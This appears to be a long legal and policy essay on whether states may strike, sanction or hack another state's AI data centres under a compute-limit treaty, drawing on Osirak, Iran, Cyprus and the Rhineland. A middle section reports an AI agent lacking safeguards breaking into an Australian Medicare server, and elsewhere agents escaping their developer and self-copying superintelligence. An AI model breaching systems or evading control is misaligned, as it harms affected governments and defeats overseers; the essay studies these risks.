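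When B is building an underground data centre, A can see only digging, concrete and power lines. It has to infer that chips will arrive, that B will use them for a prohibited run, and that the run will be dangerous. Even building underground is ambiguous, because it hides the site from satellites but also protects it from bombs, and B would want protection if A had been talking about bombing data centres. The case for waiting is therefore strongest during construction, but A may never have a better opportunity to attack. The site has no finished model that anyone could copy and carry away, and once the roof is on, A's weapons may not reach the chips.

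A leader's vow to reach superintelligence first is a weak basis for a trigger. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's announcement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America leads China and will stay ahead. A listener in Beijing could take this as a plan for domination or as a boast to voters. By Walzer's standard for boasts, it is not a threat on its own, and wanting to win a race is different from wanting to injure the loser. Leaders could also easily avoid a trigger that covered speeches by keeping their ambition quiet.

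### When building is the dangerous act

Some people would say that the difference between conduct and capability disappears for AI. B resembles Rodin's jealous husband, who has yet to decide what to do, only if B keeps control of the model. A superintelligence that nobody can control could do harm without any further decision by B. Training it would be more like switching on the killing machine, and so would count as conduct that creates a present risk, even if B's leaders had good intentions.

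The same people add that there may be no later chance to respond. A state that waits for an enemy to fuel its missiles can still retaliate after they land, and the enemy knows it. An escaped superintelligence might copy itself onto computers in many countries, and threats of retaliation would not deter it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder control problems to appear only once AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from failure. They also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable by the standards governments apply elsewhere. Nuclear regulators, for example, impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

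This argument succeeds if B's run really will produce a system that nobody can control, but that is a forecast, and experts disagree about every part of it. Rendall and colleagues take the danger very seriously, yet they call future AI capabilities highly uncertain and present measurements of them imprecise and often wrong. In 2023, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved much earlier, which is alarming but also shows how unstable these estimates are. The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for both sides, because the agents escaped without their own developer noticing, but their victim detected and contained the intrusion. People can therefore still recover from losing control of AI systems as capable as these, though this is little evidence about much more capable systems.

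The forecast would also justify far too much force. According to Scher and colleagues, many AI companies openly aim to surpass people at all cognitive tasks, and they all train their models in broadly similar ways. If B's project is dangerous enough to bomb, so is nearly every other frontier project, including A's. B could use A's argument to justify attacking A, and a frightened third state could use it against both. The argument would still apply if the probability were very small, because even a 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent chance of extinction is an enormous expected loss.

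A could answer that it has stopped its own projects and that the agreement fixes where the danger begins. Stopping would strengthen A's position, because A would be asking B to do only what A had already done. The fixed limit helps less, because A and B would set it well below the point where they expected danger, as Scher and colleagues do. The collapse of the distinction between dangerous activity and feared capability therefore supports strict limits, close inspection and early sanctions more than it supports bombing a building as soon as B exceeds the limit.

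### When the danger is an accident

Walzer's condition on intent seems to leave A with no right to stop a disaster that B is about to cause by mistake. This is a problem mainly before the harm begins. Once a system is wrecking A's hospitals, A may disconnect or disable it, whatever B intended.

Philosophers have written extensively about "innocent threats", people who endanger others through no fault of their own. In Robert Nozick's example, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), someone throws a man down a well. You are at the bottom, and he will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you may kill him, though he is blameless, because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka disagreed, arguing that the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is. If Thomson is right, A might sometimes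 be justified in using force against people who mean it no harm.

Jeff McMahan describes a careful driver whose well-maintained car swerves towards a pedestrian in a freak accident. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk to others. B's engineers resemble the driver more than the falling man, because they chose their jobs. Cleaners at the data centre and families living nearby are bystanders, and A would need a separate justification for killing them.

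But in both examples the danger is nearly certain and has already started, because the man is falling and the car has left the road. Nobody thinks the pedestrian would have been justified in shooting the driver in her garage that morning. A training run that might go wrong is much more like that earlier case. The examples help show that B's good intentions don't rule out action by A, but A would still need strong evidence that a disaster was coming.

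Reckless endangerment is a closer comparison because it is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person commits it by recklessly putting somebody in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the prosecution need not prove any wish to harm.

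Developers in B who had warned of the risk and carried on might find it hard to deny that they knew of it. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 per cent, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It would be harder to show that the risk was unjustifiable, since B would point to its precautions, the diseases it hoped to cure, and A's own laboratories.

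A could replace intent with recklessness in Walzer's test. A would then have to show that B knew of a specific danger, received a clear warning and refused to stop. This preserves much of the purpose of Walzer's condition, which was to ensure that the target had done something wrong and had not merely become frightening. The warning also matters in practice, because B has its own reasons to shut down a system if A can convince it that the system is dangerous.

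Recklessness still justifies less than intent does. Within a state, the police can stop a dangerous driver and a court can punish him, but his neighbours can't burn down his house. States have no police force above them, so A might have to act for itself if B ignored every warning. That is a reason to permit some action, but A would then be the judge in its own case.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI system broke into a foreign government's computers, though no state had ordered it to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that ministers tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health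 agency. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run its own commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the email the next day, twelve weeks after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard of it about a week later.

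Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. He said the agent had opened public and non-public files, but investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He had already told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company took far too long to report the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

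The harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, though he compared the agent's actions to scaling a fence. A trigger limited to serious harm would not have covered it. Even if the harm had been serious, the trigger would have operated months too late to stop it, and any response would have been a punishment or an attempt to prevent the next breach. The conduct, running a model with internet access and without the usual safeguards, mattered more for prevention. The capability was the most worrying part, since a model that can get into a statistics server by accident might deliberately get into a more important system.

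Australia directed its response mainly at the conduct. The government began a forensic investigation and a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, attributed the incident to "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public OpenAI model. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models misbehave and open the models to evaluation. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties.

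One recommendation addresses the missing intent. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does something harmful and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Under existing law, the police had opened no criminal investigation of OpenAI and said that nobody had formally reported a crime. American lawyers see a similar gap. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed, because a company would have to be at least reckless. But he says that now that such an attack has happened, it will be easier to prove that a company could have foreseen another. By the same reasoning, a government would be more culpable for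 letting a laboratory repeat a known mistake than for failing to anticipate it the first time.

Albanese took his complaint to a company, although the company was American and the breach crossed a border. That fits the usual rules. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that a state commits an international wrong only if conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. This covers the acts of its own organs, of bodies exercising governmental authority and, in some circumstances, of private groups acting on its behalf. A private company running its own tests is not normally in any of these groups. Lawyers also disagree about AI systems that act on their own. A post on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the existing rules can cover them. It disagrees with the scholar Jaemin Lee, who suspects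 that it may become unfair to blame an owner who neither knew of the system's actions nor controlled them.

Under these rules, B would be responsible for the breach if its army ran the agent, but might not be if a private laboratory ran the same agent on the same chips. This would give B a reason to leave its riskiest research to companies. B would still have some responsibility for the laboratory, because the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. But this requires B to have known, and in the Medicare case even OpenAI did not know for weeks. A and B could instead agree that each state is responsible for stopping any prohibited run on its territory, whoever carries it out. B would then be in breach if it failed to stop the laboratory, and A could demand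 that it do so without pretending that B had ordered an attack.

It also helped that Australia and the United States are allies. Policy experts cited in *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026) expected the breach to strain relations, but there was no question of retaliation. *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Australia's cybersecurity agency has linked other hackers to China, Russia and North Korea. If the agent had come from a company in one of those countries, Australian officials might have been much slower to believe that the breach was an accident.

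### Osirak and Iran

No state is publicly known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI project, but states have bombed other countries' nuclear facilities for similar reasons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that French contractors were building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel called the raid self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also argued that it had to strike before the reactor was fuelled, because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over the city. Israel was responding to a feared capability, since it could see a nearly finished reactor but had to infer that Iraq would secretly make plutonium in it, build a bomb and use the bomb against Israel.

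Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found no breach of its obligations. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously in Resolution 487, calling it a clear violation of the United Nations Charter and a serious threat to the inspection system. It also said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said it did so only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation left open whether a strike might be acceptable after diplomacy had failed.

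Israel had more evidence to cite when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The IAEA had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the level used in weapons. The day before the attack, the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. But the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel said Iran could produce one within months. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June and told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Inspectors had documented the stockpile and the breach, but whether Iran had decided to build a bomb was still a matter of inference.

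Other states were more divided than in 1981. Russia, China and many Arab governments condemned the attacks, but the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council adopted no resolution against the strikes. The simplest explanation is that the United States had taken part in the bombing and holds a veto, though the lack of a resolution could also reflect growing acceptance of preventive force or suggest that Iran's breaches mattered.

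The raid on Osirak probably delayed one of Iraq's routes to a bomb but led it to pursue another. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. This method was slower and harder, but by 1991 it had brought Iraq close to being able to make a weapon. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would have wanted a bomb anyway and that a working reactor might have given him one sooner. That is possible, but the reactor would have operated under inspection and with French technicians present. The secret programme had neither constraint, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

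The 2025 strikes on Iran did more damage, but they also led to a greater loss of information. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the nuclear programme at only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, and inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, citing Iran's missiles as well as its nuclear programme. Russia and China condemned this attack too. The attackers evidently did not think the first strikes had delayed the programme enough. It is too early to say how much the second war delayed it, or whether the war made Iran's leaders more determined to have a bomb.

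Strikes do not always drive a programme into secrecy. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But an AI project would probably be easier to restart in secret than a reactor. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation that training requires. At that rate, if a strike delayed B by two years, B would need only a ninth as many chips to do the same training in the same time. It could put those chips in a much smaller building, and after the first attack it would have strong reason to keep inspectors out.

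## Whether a state can consent in advance to force against it

B would have signed a treaty allowing A to act against it if it broke the limit, whereas Iraq never agreed to the raid on Osirak and Iran never agreed to the strikes on its nuclear sites. Lawyers disagree about whether B's signature could make an attack lawful, especially if its government objects just before the attack happens.

### The ban on force

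Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Two express exceptions matter here. The Security Council may authorise force to keep or restore the peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Council is unlikely to authorise force against a leading AI power, since the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

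Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and say that self-defence begins only once an attack has started. Others, with the support of the American and British governments, say that it also covers imminent attacks, and often cite the Caroline correspondence. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General took this wider view in 2004 but added that a state facing a more distant danger must go to the Security Council. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, replied that nobody should reinterpret Article 51. The American security strategy of 2002 took the broadest view, arguing that the idea of imminence had to change because enemies could hide their weapons and use them without warning. Few governments have accepted this. The International Court of Justice has never ruled on imminent attacks, but in 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of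 the Congo and Uganda, it held that Article 51 does not let a state use force merely to protect its perceived security interests.

A training run is not an armed attack, and it would count as an imminent one only on a very loose reading of "imminent". The UN Charter also barely addresses preparations for force. Lubin notes in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that massing troops or weapons on a border could amount to an unlawful threat of force, but he finds the law on threats underdeveloped. So the only legal ground a state has for attacking another state's data centre may be that other state's consent.

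### The argument from consent

The Charter does not mention consent, but lawyers generally accept that a state may allow foreign forces to fight on its territory. Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013), in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention*, argue that it may also do so by treaty, years ahead. Applied to A and B, the argument is:

1. A state may permit another state to use force on its territory, and force that it permits does not violate Article 2(4).
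2. It may give this permission before the event.
3. It may give it in a treaty that sets conditions.
4. So if B has agreed by treaty that A may attack a data centre when B breaks the limit, an attack within those terms is lawful.

The first premise is true in the usual cases, such as when a government invites foreign troops to help it fight rebels. But in those cases the government and the troops are on the same side. A would be attacking something that B's government was trying to protect, and it is much less obvious that the premise covers force the government is resisting.

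The second premise has good support from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts often rely on its 2001 articles on state responsibility, although these are not a treaty. Under Article 20, if a state validly consents to a particular act, that act does not wrong the state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. In its commentary, the Commission accepts that a state may consent in advance. The consent must be freely given and clearly established, and it must come from someone with authority to give it. Nobody may presume consent just because the state would have agreed if asked.

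Consent applies only within its agreed limits. A state that agrees to host foreign troops for a year has not agreed to host them for a day longer. If B has agreed to a cyber operation confined to one data centre, bombing the building would be outside its consent. But the commentary distinguishes these limits from side conditions. If the troops fail to pay the agreed rent, they break a promise, but the host's consent to their presence still stands. A and B therefore need to specify whether the panel's ruling is a limit on B's consent or a side condition. If it were only a side condition, A could attack without waiting for the panel and argue that it had merely skipped a procedure.

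Consent also has to be free. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the Charter. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead an agreement, and suggest using economic sanctions if other states need stronger incentives to join. Economic pressure does not normally make a treaty void, although some developing countries wanted the Convention to say it did. But if A threatened to bomb the data centres of any state that refused to sign, the signatures it obtained that way would have no legal effect.

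### Peremptory norms

A more basic objection is that states are not allowed to make this kind of treaty at all. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if, when it is concluded, it conflicts with a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. For example, two states cannot make genocide or slavery lawful by treaty. *Article 53*, a commentary on the provision, explains that the aim is to stop individual states' consent from eroding the international community's essential rules.

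Under Article 26 of the Commission's articles, the circumstances that normally excuse a wrongful act, including consent, likewise cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. The Commission lists the prohibition of aggression among these norms. Some scholars doubt that the whole ban on force is peremptory, but most lawyers think at least its core is.

The American lawyer Louis Henkin relied on this reasoning after the United States invaded Panama in 1989. The American government cited the Panama Canal treaties in support of the invasion, and Henkin replied that a treaty permitting it would have been void. Michael Reisman made a similar argument about a 1921 treaty under which the Soviet Union claimed a right to send troops into Iran.

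Hathaway and colleagues answer that force used with a state's consent does not breach the ban, so there is no breach to excuse. In the same way, taking a car with the owner's permission is not theft. The Commission's commentary partly supports their view. It says that no state can release another from the ban on genocide, but that consent can matter when applying some peremptory norms, such as when a state accepts a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose.

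The answer works well when the car's owner agrees at the time. B, however, agreed in an earlier treaty and objects now, like an owner who signed a note five years ago and is now telling the stranger who holds it to go away.

### When the government objects

Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, holds that a state may withdraw its consent to intervention at any time, even if a treaty says otherwise. Eliav Lieblich agrees, arguing that force breaches Article 2(4) as soon as the state withdraws its consent, and that no treaty can change this because the ban on force is peremptory. The Institut de droit international, a private body of senior international lawyers, took a similar position in a 2011 resolution on military assistance. The resolution requires a state that has agreed to assistance by treaty to still request it in the particular case, and allows the state to withdraw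 its consent at any time.

Hathaway and colleagues think this misunderstands sovereignty. A state that can never bind its future self has less power than one that can, just as a person who could not make contracts would be less free. They add that a state must follow a treaty's own rules on withdrawal and cannot leave just by announcing that it no longer agrees. Even a state that believes the treaty is void must, under the Vienna Convention, notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object.

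In 2005 the International Court of Justice said that the Congo could withdraw its permission for Ugandan troops on its territory at any time, without formalities, because it had given that permission without a treaty. Hathaway and colleagues infer that permission given by treaty would be harder to withdraw. The inference is reasonable, but the Court did not draw it, and the Ugandan troops were originally there to help against rebels, not to attack the Congolese state.

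The best comparison in favour of irrevocable advance consent is with the United Nations Charter. A member state cannot stop a military operation authorised by the Security Council by revoking its consent to the Charter the night before. But the Charter contains both the ban on force and the Council's power to authorise it, and Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. An agreement between two states has no such priority, so the Charter prevails if the two conflict.

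B could still be bound by the treaty without A being allowed to attack. States normally may not use force to make each other keep treaty promises. If B had promised to hand over an island and then refused, A could go to court or impose sanctions, but it could not invade. A defender of the trigger agreement would say that this promise is different because B promised to let A use force. That is the best available reply, but it assumes the point in dispute, that the promise still counts as consent after B has taken it back.

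The American lawyer David Wippman takes a position between these in *Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?* (1995). In a passage that Hathaway and colleagues cite, he writes that if the government represents the state as a whole when the intervention happens, its decision may adequately express the state's will. The treaty would then matter most when the state had split and its government represented only part of it. Hathaway and colleagues likewise suggest that when rivals claim to govern, it can be unclear who has the authority to withdraw. Neither point helps A much if B has a stable government that controls the country and wants to finish its training run.

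### Cyprus

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus shows what can happen when a treaty is vague about whether a state has consented to force. Britain, Greece and Turkey signed it with the newly independent Republic of Cyprus. The three guarantors promised to protect the republic's independence and the basic articles of its constitution, which divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Article IV required them to consult one another if anyone breached the treaty. If they could not act together, each could "take action" alone, but only to restore what the treaty had set up.

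On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government organised a coup against the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later to ask Britain to act with him. Britain declined, and on 20 July Turkish forces landed in Cyprus. Ecevit said that Turkey was fulfilling its legal responsibility as a guarantor, but he would not say whether he meant to restore Makarios.

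The treaty permits "action" without saying whether this includes military action. *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) retells the historian Stephen Xydis's account of how this wording was chosen. In that account, Turkey's negotiators wanted the word "military" in the text, but the Greeks refused because they thought the Charter forbade it. The two sides deliberately settled on wording that each could read in its own way. They still disagreed about its meaning fifteen years later, when Turkish troops landed in Cyprus.

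Lawyers have disagreed about what the article means and whether it is valid. Ian Brownlie, a British authority on the use of force, wrote that states may lawfully give others a right of armed intervention by treaty. Elihu Lauterpacht advised the Cypriot government in 1964 that the treaty was valid but did not permit armed intervention. When a parliamentary committee asked the British foreign secretary whether Britain had been entitled to use force, he answered, "I dare say legally we had". Kareklas concludes that the article does not expressly authorise force and would conflict with a peremptory norm if it did. Cyprus argued in the 1960s that stronger states had imposed the whole settlement on it, but never quite claimed that the settlement was therefore void.

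A legal opinion published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs defends the treaty on narrower grounds. It concedes that the ban on force is now peremptory, but points out that the Vienna Convention is not retroactive and that, before 1969, lawyers still disputed whether peremptory norms existed. Article IV might therefore have been valid when the parties signed it. A and B could not use this defence for a treaty they signed today, whether or not it works for one signed in 1960.

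Turkey's case was strongest in July, because the coup had plainly broken the constitutional order and its leaders had little claim to speak for the island. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, described the landing as the exercise of a treaty right. But the coup collapsed within days, and in mid-August Turkey launched a second offensive that left it in control of more than a third of Cyprus, where its troops remain. The Security Council had demanded an end to foreign military intervention on the day of the landing, and after the second offensive it formally disapproved of Turkey's actions. Dividing the island could not re-establish the state of affairs that the treaty had created, so even lawyers who think Article IV permitted force have trouble defending the second offensive.

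The treaty let each guarantor judge for itself whether it could act alone and what action was needed. It stated a purpose but put nobody in charge of checking that Turkey kept to that purpose.

### The African Union

The African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, is much clearer. Article 4(h) gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances", which it lists as war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. A member that wants to leave the Union must give a year's notice and meet its obligations during that year.

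Critics point out that the Charter bars regional organisations from taking "enforcement action" without the Security Council's authorisation. Peter Harrell replies that this rule covers only force that would otherwise breach Article 2(4), and that force under the Act would not breach it because the members have consented. Hathaway and colleagues agree. This reply also depends on consent, so it will not convince anyone who thinks a government can revoke its consent.

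The Union came closest to testing the article in Burundi. In December 2015, after months of political killings, its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 to protect civilians and gave the government four days to accept it. If Burundi refused, the Council would recommend that the Assembly invoke Article 4(h). Burundi's president said his country would fight the troops as invaders. At a summit the next month, the other leaders decided not to send the force without Burundi's agreement and sent a delegation instead.

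The members of a treaty with explicit advance consent still asked for consent again when the time came. They may have doubted their legal right to act, or disliked the cost of the operation and the precedent it would set for their own countries. Either explanation is a problem for A, because it would be relying on the kind of promise that African governments would not enforce even against a small, poor state, and B may have nuclear weapons.

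The case for holding B to its word is also weaker than it is for Burundi. Hathaway and colleagues defend these treaties as a way for a state to protect its people if its institutions fail, and the events listed in Article 4(h) are among the worst crimes a government can commit. A training run that exceeds a limit is not a crime against anyone in B. B could say that it signed partly to protect its own population if the limit is meant to stop it from losing control of its AI, but if the limit is meant to stop B from becoming dominant, B signed mainly to reassure A.

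The voting rules matter too. Under a similar mechanism in the Economic Community of West African States, a nine-member council can authorise intervention by a two-thirds vote of the members present, and six members make a quorum. Hathaway and colleagues calculate that as few as four states could send troops into another, which they consider too few. Three engineers on the panel that A and B have appointed would be enough to start the process.

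### A party, a former party and an outsider

Suppose the agreement between A and B is open to other states. B has signed it, C never joined, and D signed it but later withdrew. B, C and D each train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.

| Target | Has it broken the agreement? | Has it consented to A's response? |
|---|---|---|
| B, a party | Yes | Yes on paper, but lawyers dispute whether this covers force that B now opposes |
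| D, a former party | Only if the run took place before its withdrawal took effect | Not to any response to a later run |
| C, an outsider | No | No |

D's position depends on when it gives notice of withdrawal. If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to leave only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only with twelve months' notice. Hathaway and colleagues recommend a one-year delay for treaties that permit intervention, so that a government cannot avoid intervention by withdrawing as soon as it expects it. A large data centre can pass the limit in days, so without a delay D could announce its withdrawal and lawfully finish a prohibited model the same week.

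Once the notice period ends, the agreement no longer limits what D may train. D is still responsible for earlier breaches, and A may claim compensation for them, but A could not rely on the old permission to use force against a new data centre. A state that intends to build superintelligence could therefore give notice, wait out the year and then begin.

C has no obligation to observe the limit because, under the Vienna Convention, a treaty can impose a duty on an outside state only if that state accepts the duty in writing. A and B can give up only their own rights. Even if 190 states joined and C did not, bombing C's data centre would still be an attack on a state that had made no commitment. A widely accepted limit could in time become customary law, which binds states without their signature. No such custom exists for training compute, and a state that objected consistently while one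 was forming could generally stay outside it.

This gap is serious because the states outside the agreement may be the ones that most need to be stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted their own projects without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. They want the coalition to bring other countries in or suppress AI development that would pose a threat, but consent can't justify using force to suppress development in countries that haven't joined. The most secure legal route would be through the Security Council, whose decisions bind every member of the United Nations. If the United States and China really led the agreement, neither would veto the other's resolutions, but Russia, Britain or France still could.

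### Sanctions and countermeasures

Most of what A might do to B or C does not involve force, and the law restricts those measures less. A may stop selling chips to either state or refuse visas to its officials, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty, such as a trade agreement. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs does not usually prohibit them, because it forbids only coercive intervention, as Kunig explains in *Intervention, Prohibition of*. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that even an American trade embargo did not violate that rule.

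Some sanctions go further. If A seizes money belonging to B's central bank, for instance, it may breach B's immunity from such measures. A would then need a justification, and *The Principle of Non-Intervention* lists countermeasures among the possible ones, along with consent and authorisation by the Security Council. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's earlier wrong. According to the International Law Commission's articles, it must meet several conditions:

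- The other state really has committed a wrong against the state that responds.
- The response involves no force and is in proportion to the injury.
- Its aim is to make the other state comply or repair the damage, and it ends when that has happened.
- As far as possible, its effects are reversible.
- The responding state first demands compliance, gives notice and offers to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

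Even if its clause on force is void, the agreement gives A the right to take countermeasures if B exceeds the limit. B's training run would otherwise be lawful, but B has promised to respect the limit, so exceeding it is a wrong against A. A has no such right against C for the same run, because C has not promised to respect the limit.

A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If B turns out not to have broken the limit, A has acted unlawfully, however good its evidence looked. The panel reduces this risk, but if its decisions bind both states, A must suspend its countermeasures once B has stopped the run and the dispute is before the panel.

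A might try to justify action against C by pleading necessity, which does not require any wrongdoing by C. Under the Commission's Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough. But experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, so A would struggle to show certainty. A also can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, which could rule out any state that had spent years racing to build the same technology. In any case, the Commission did not intend necessity to justify armed force.

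### When a cyber operation counts as force

A cyber operation against B's data centre can be a countermeasure only if it is not a use of force. No treaty defines when a cyber operation is a use of force. The most influential attempt to do so is the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by independent experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. They concluded that a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. They agreed that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was a use of force.

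By that test, an operation that destroyed B's chips would very probably be force, and one that cut off power to a city and killed hospital patients certainly would be. An operation that only interrupted the training run for a week probably would not. Deleting a finished model is harder to classify because it breaks nothing physical, but B may have spent billions on the model, and some governments, including France's, do not rule out that an operation could be force without causing physical damage. A could also hardly call the deletion reversible if it had erased every copy.

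Even an operation that falls well short of force may violate B's sovereignty. Lubin describes a sharp dispute over whether entering another state's networks without permission is such a violation. Some scholars hold that it is, while the Pentagon's chief lawyer said in 2020 that no rule appeared to make every such intrusion unlawful. A and B could avoid the dispute by agreeing in advance on the interruptions they will accept. B's consent to a temporary interruption would have a much stronger legal basis than its consent to a bombing, because the peremptory ban on force would not apply. B might still claim a right to revoke that consent.

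A and B would also have to decide what A may do before a breach. States sometimes place hidden software in a rival's networks during peacetime so that they can act quickly later. B's consent to an operation after a breach does not cover this, because consent extends only to the act a state has agreed to. If B's engineers found A's software in the power system of a data centre that was keeping within the limit, they could not know that A meant to wait for the panel before using it.

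## Earlier agreements that named a trigger

Other states have already agreed in advance what should happen if somebody broke a limit, as A and B would. The victors of the First World War did so for the Rhineland, and the United States proposed doing so for atomic energy in 1946. The Security Council came close to doing so for Iraq, and seven states and the European Union reached such an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015.

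| Agreement | Event named | Who judged it | Response permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties of Versailles (1919) and Locarno (1925) | German troops or fortifications in the Rhineland | The Council of the League of Nations or, in urgent cases, individual states | Unspecified "assistance" to the threatened state, and self-defence in urgent cases |
| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | Five atomic violations, such as holding a bomb | Left open; an international authority would do the inspecting | "Immediate and certain" penalties, with no veto |
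| Resolutions 687 (1991) and 1441 (2002) on Iraq | Keeping banned weapons, or failing to disclose and cooperate | The Security Council, though its members disagreed about who took the last step | "Serious consequences" |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | "Significant non-performance" | Any one participant | The return of earlier UN sanctions |

### The Rhineland

The Treaty of Versailles left the Rhineland in Germany, but Articles 42 and 43 banned German troops, manoeuvres and fortifications west of the Rhine and within 50 kilometres east of it. Under Article 44, a violation "in any manner whatever" would count as a hostile act against every state that had signed. The article did not specify how those states could respond. Britain and the United States had promised to help France if Germany attacked it, but the US Senate never considered the American promise, and the British promise never took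 effect.

While Germany was weak, the Allies enforced the ban down to small details. According to the US State Department's *Left bank of the Rhine*, an Allied conference of ambassadors decided in 1924 that army musicians in the zone violated the ban. In 1929 the conference got Germany to agree to shorten or remove 13 railway ramps.

The Locarno treaty of 1925, which Germany signed voluntarily, created two procedures for responding to a breach (printed by the State Department as *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, 1925). Under the first, a state that alleged a breach had to take it to the League of Nations Council, and if the Council agreed, the other signatories would come "immediately to the assistance" of the threatened state. Under the second, which covered a "flagrant breach", they would help without waiting for the Council, but only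 if the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and made immediate action necessary, for instance because troops were assembling in the demilitarised zone. France could use force in self-defence on much the same conditions.

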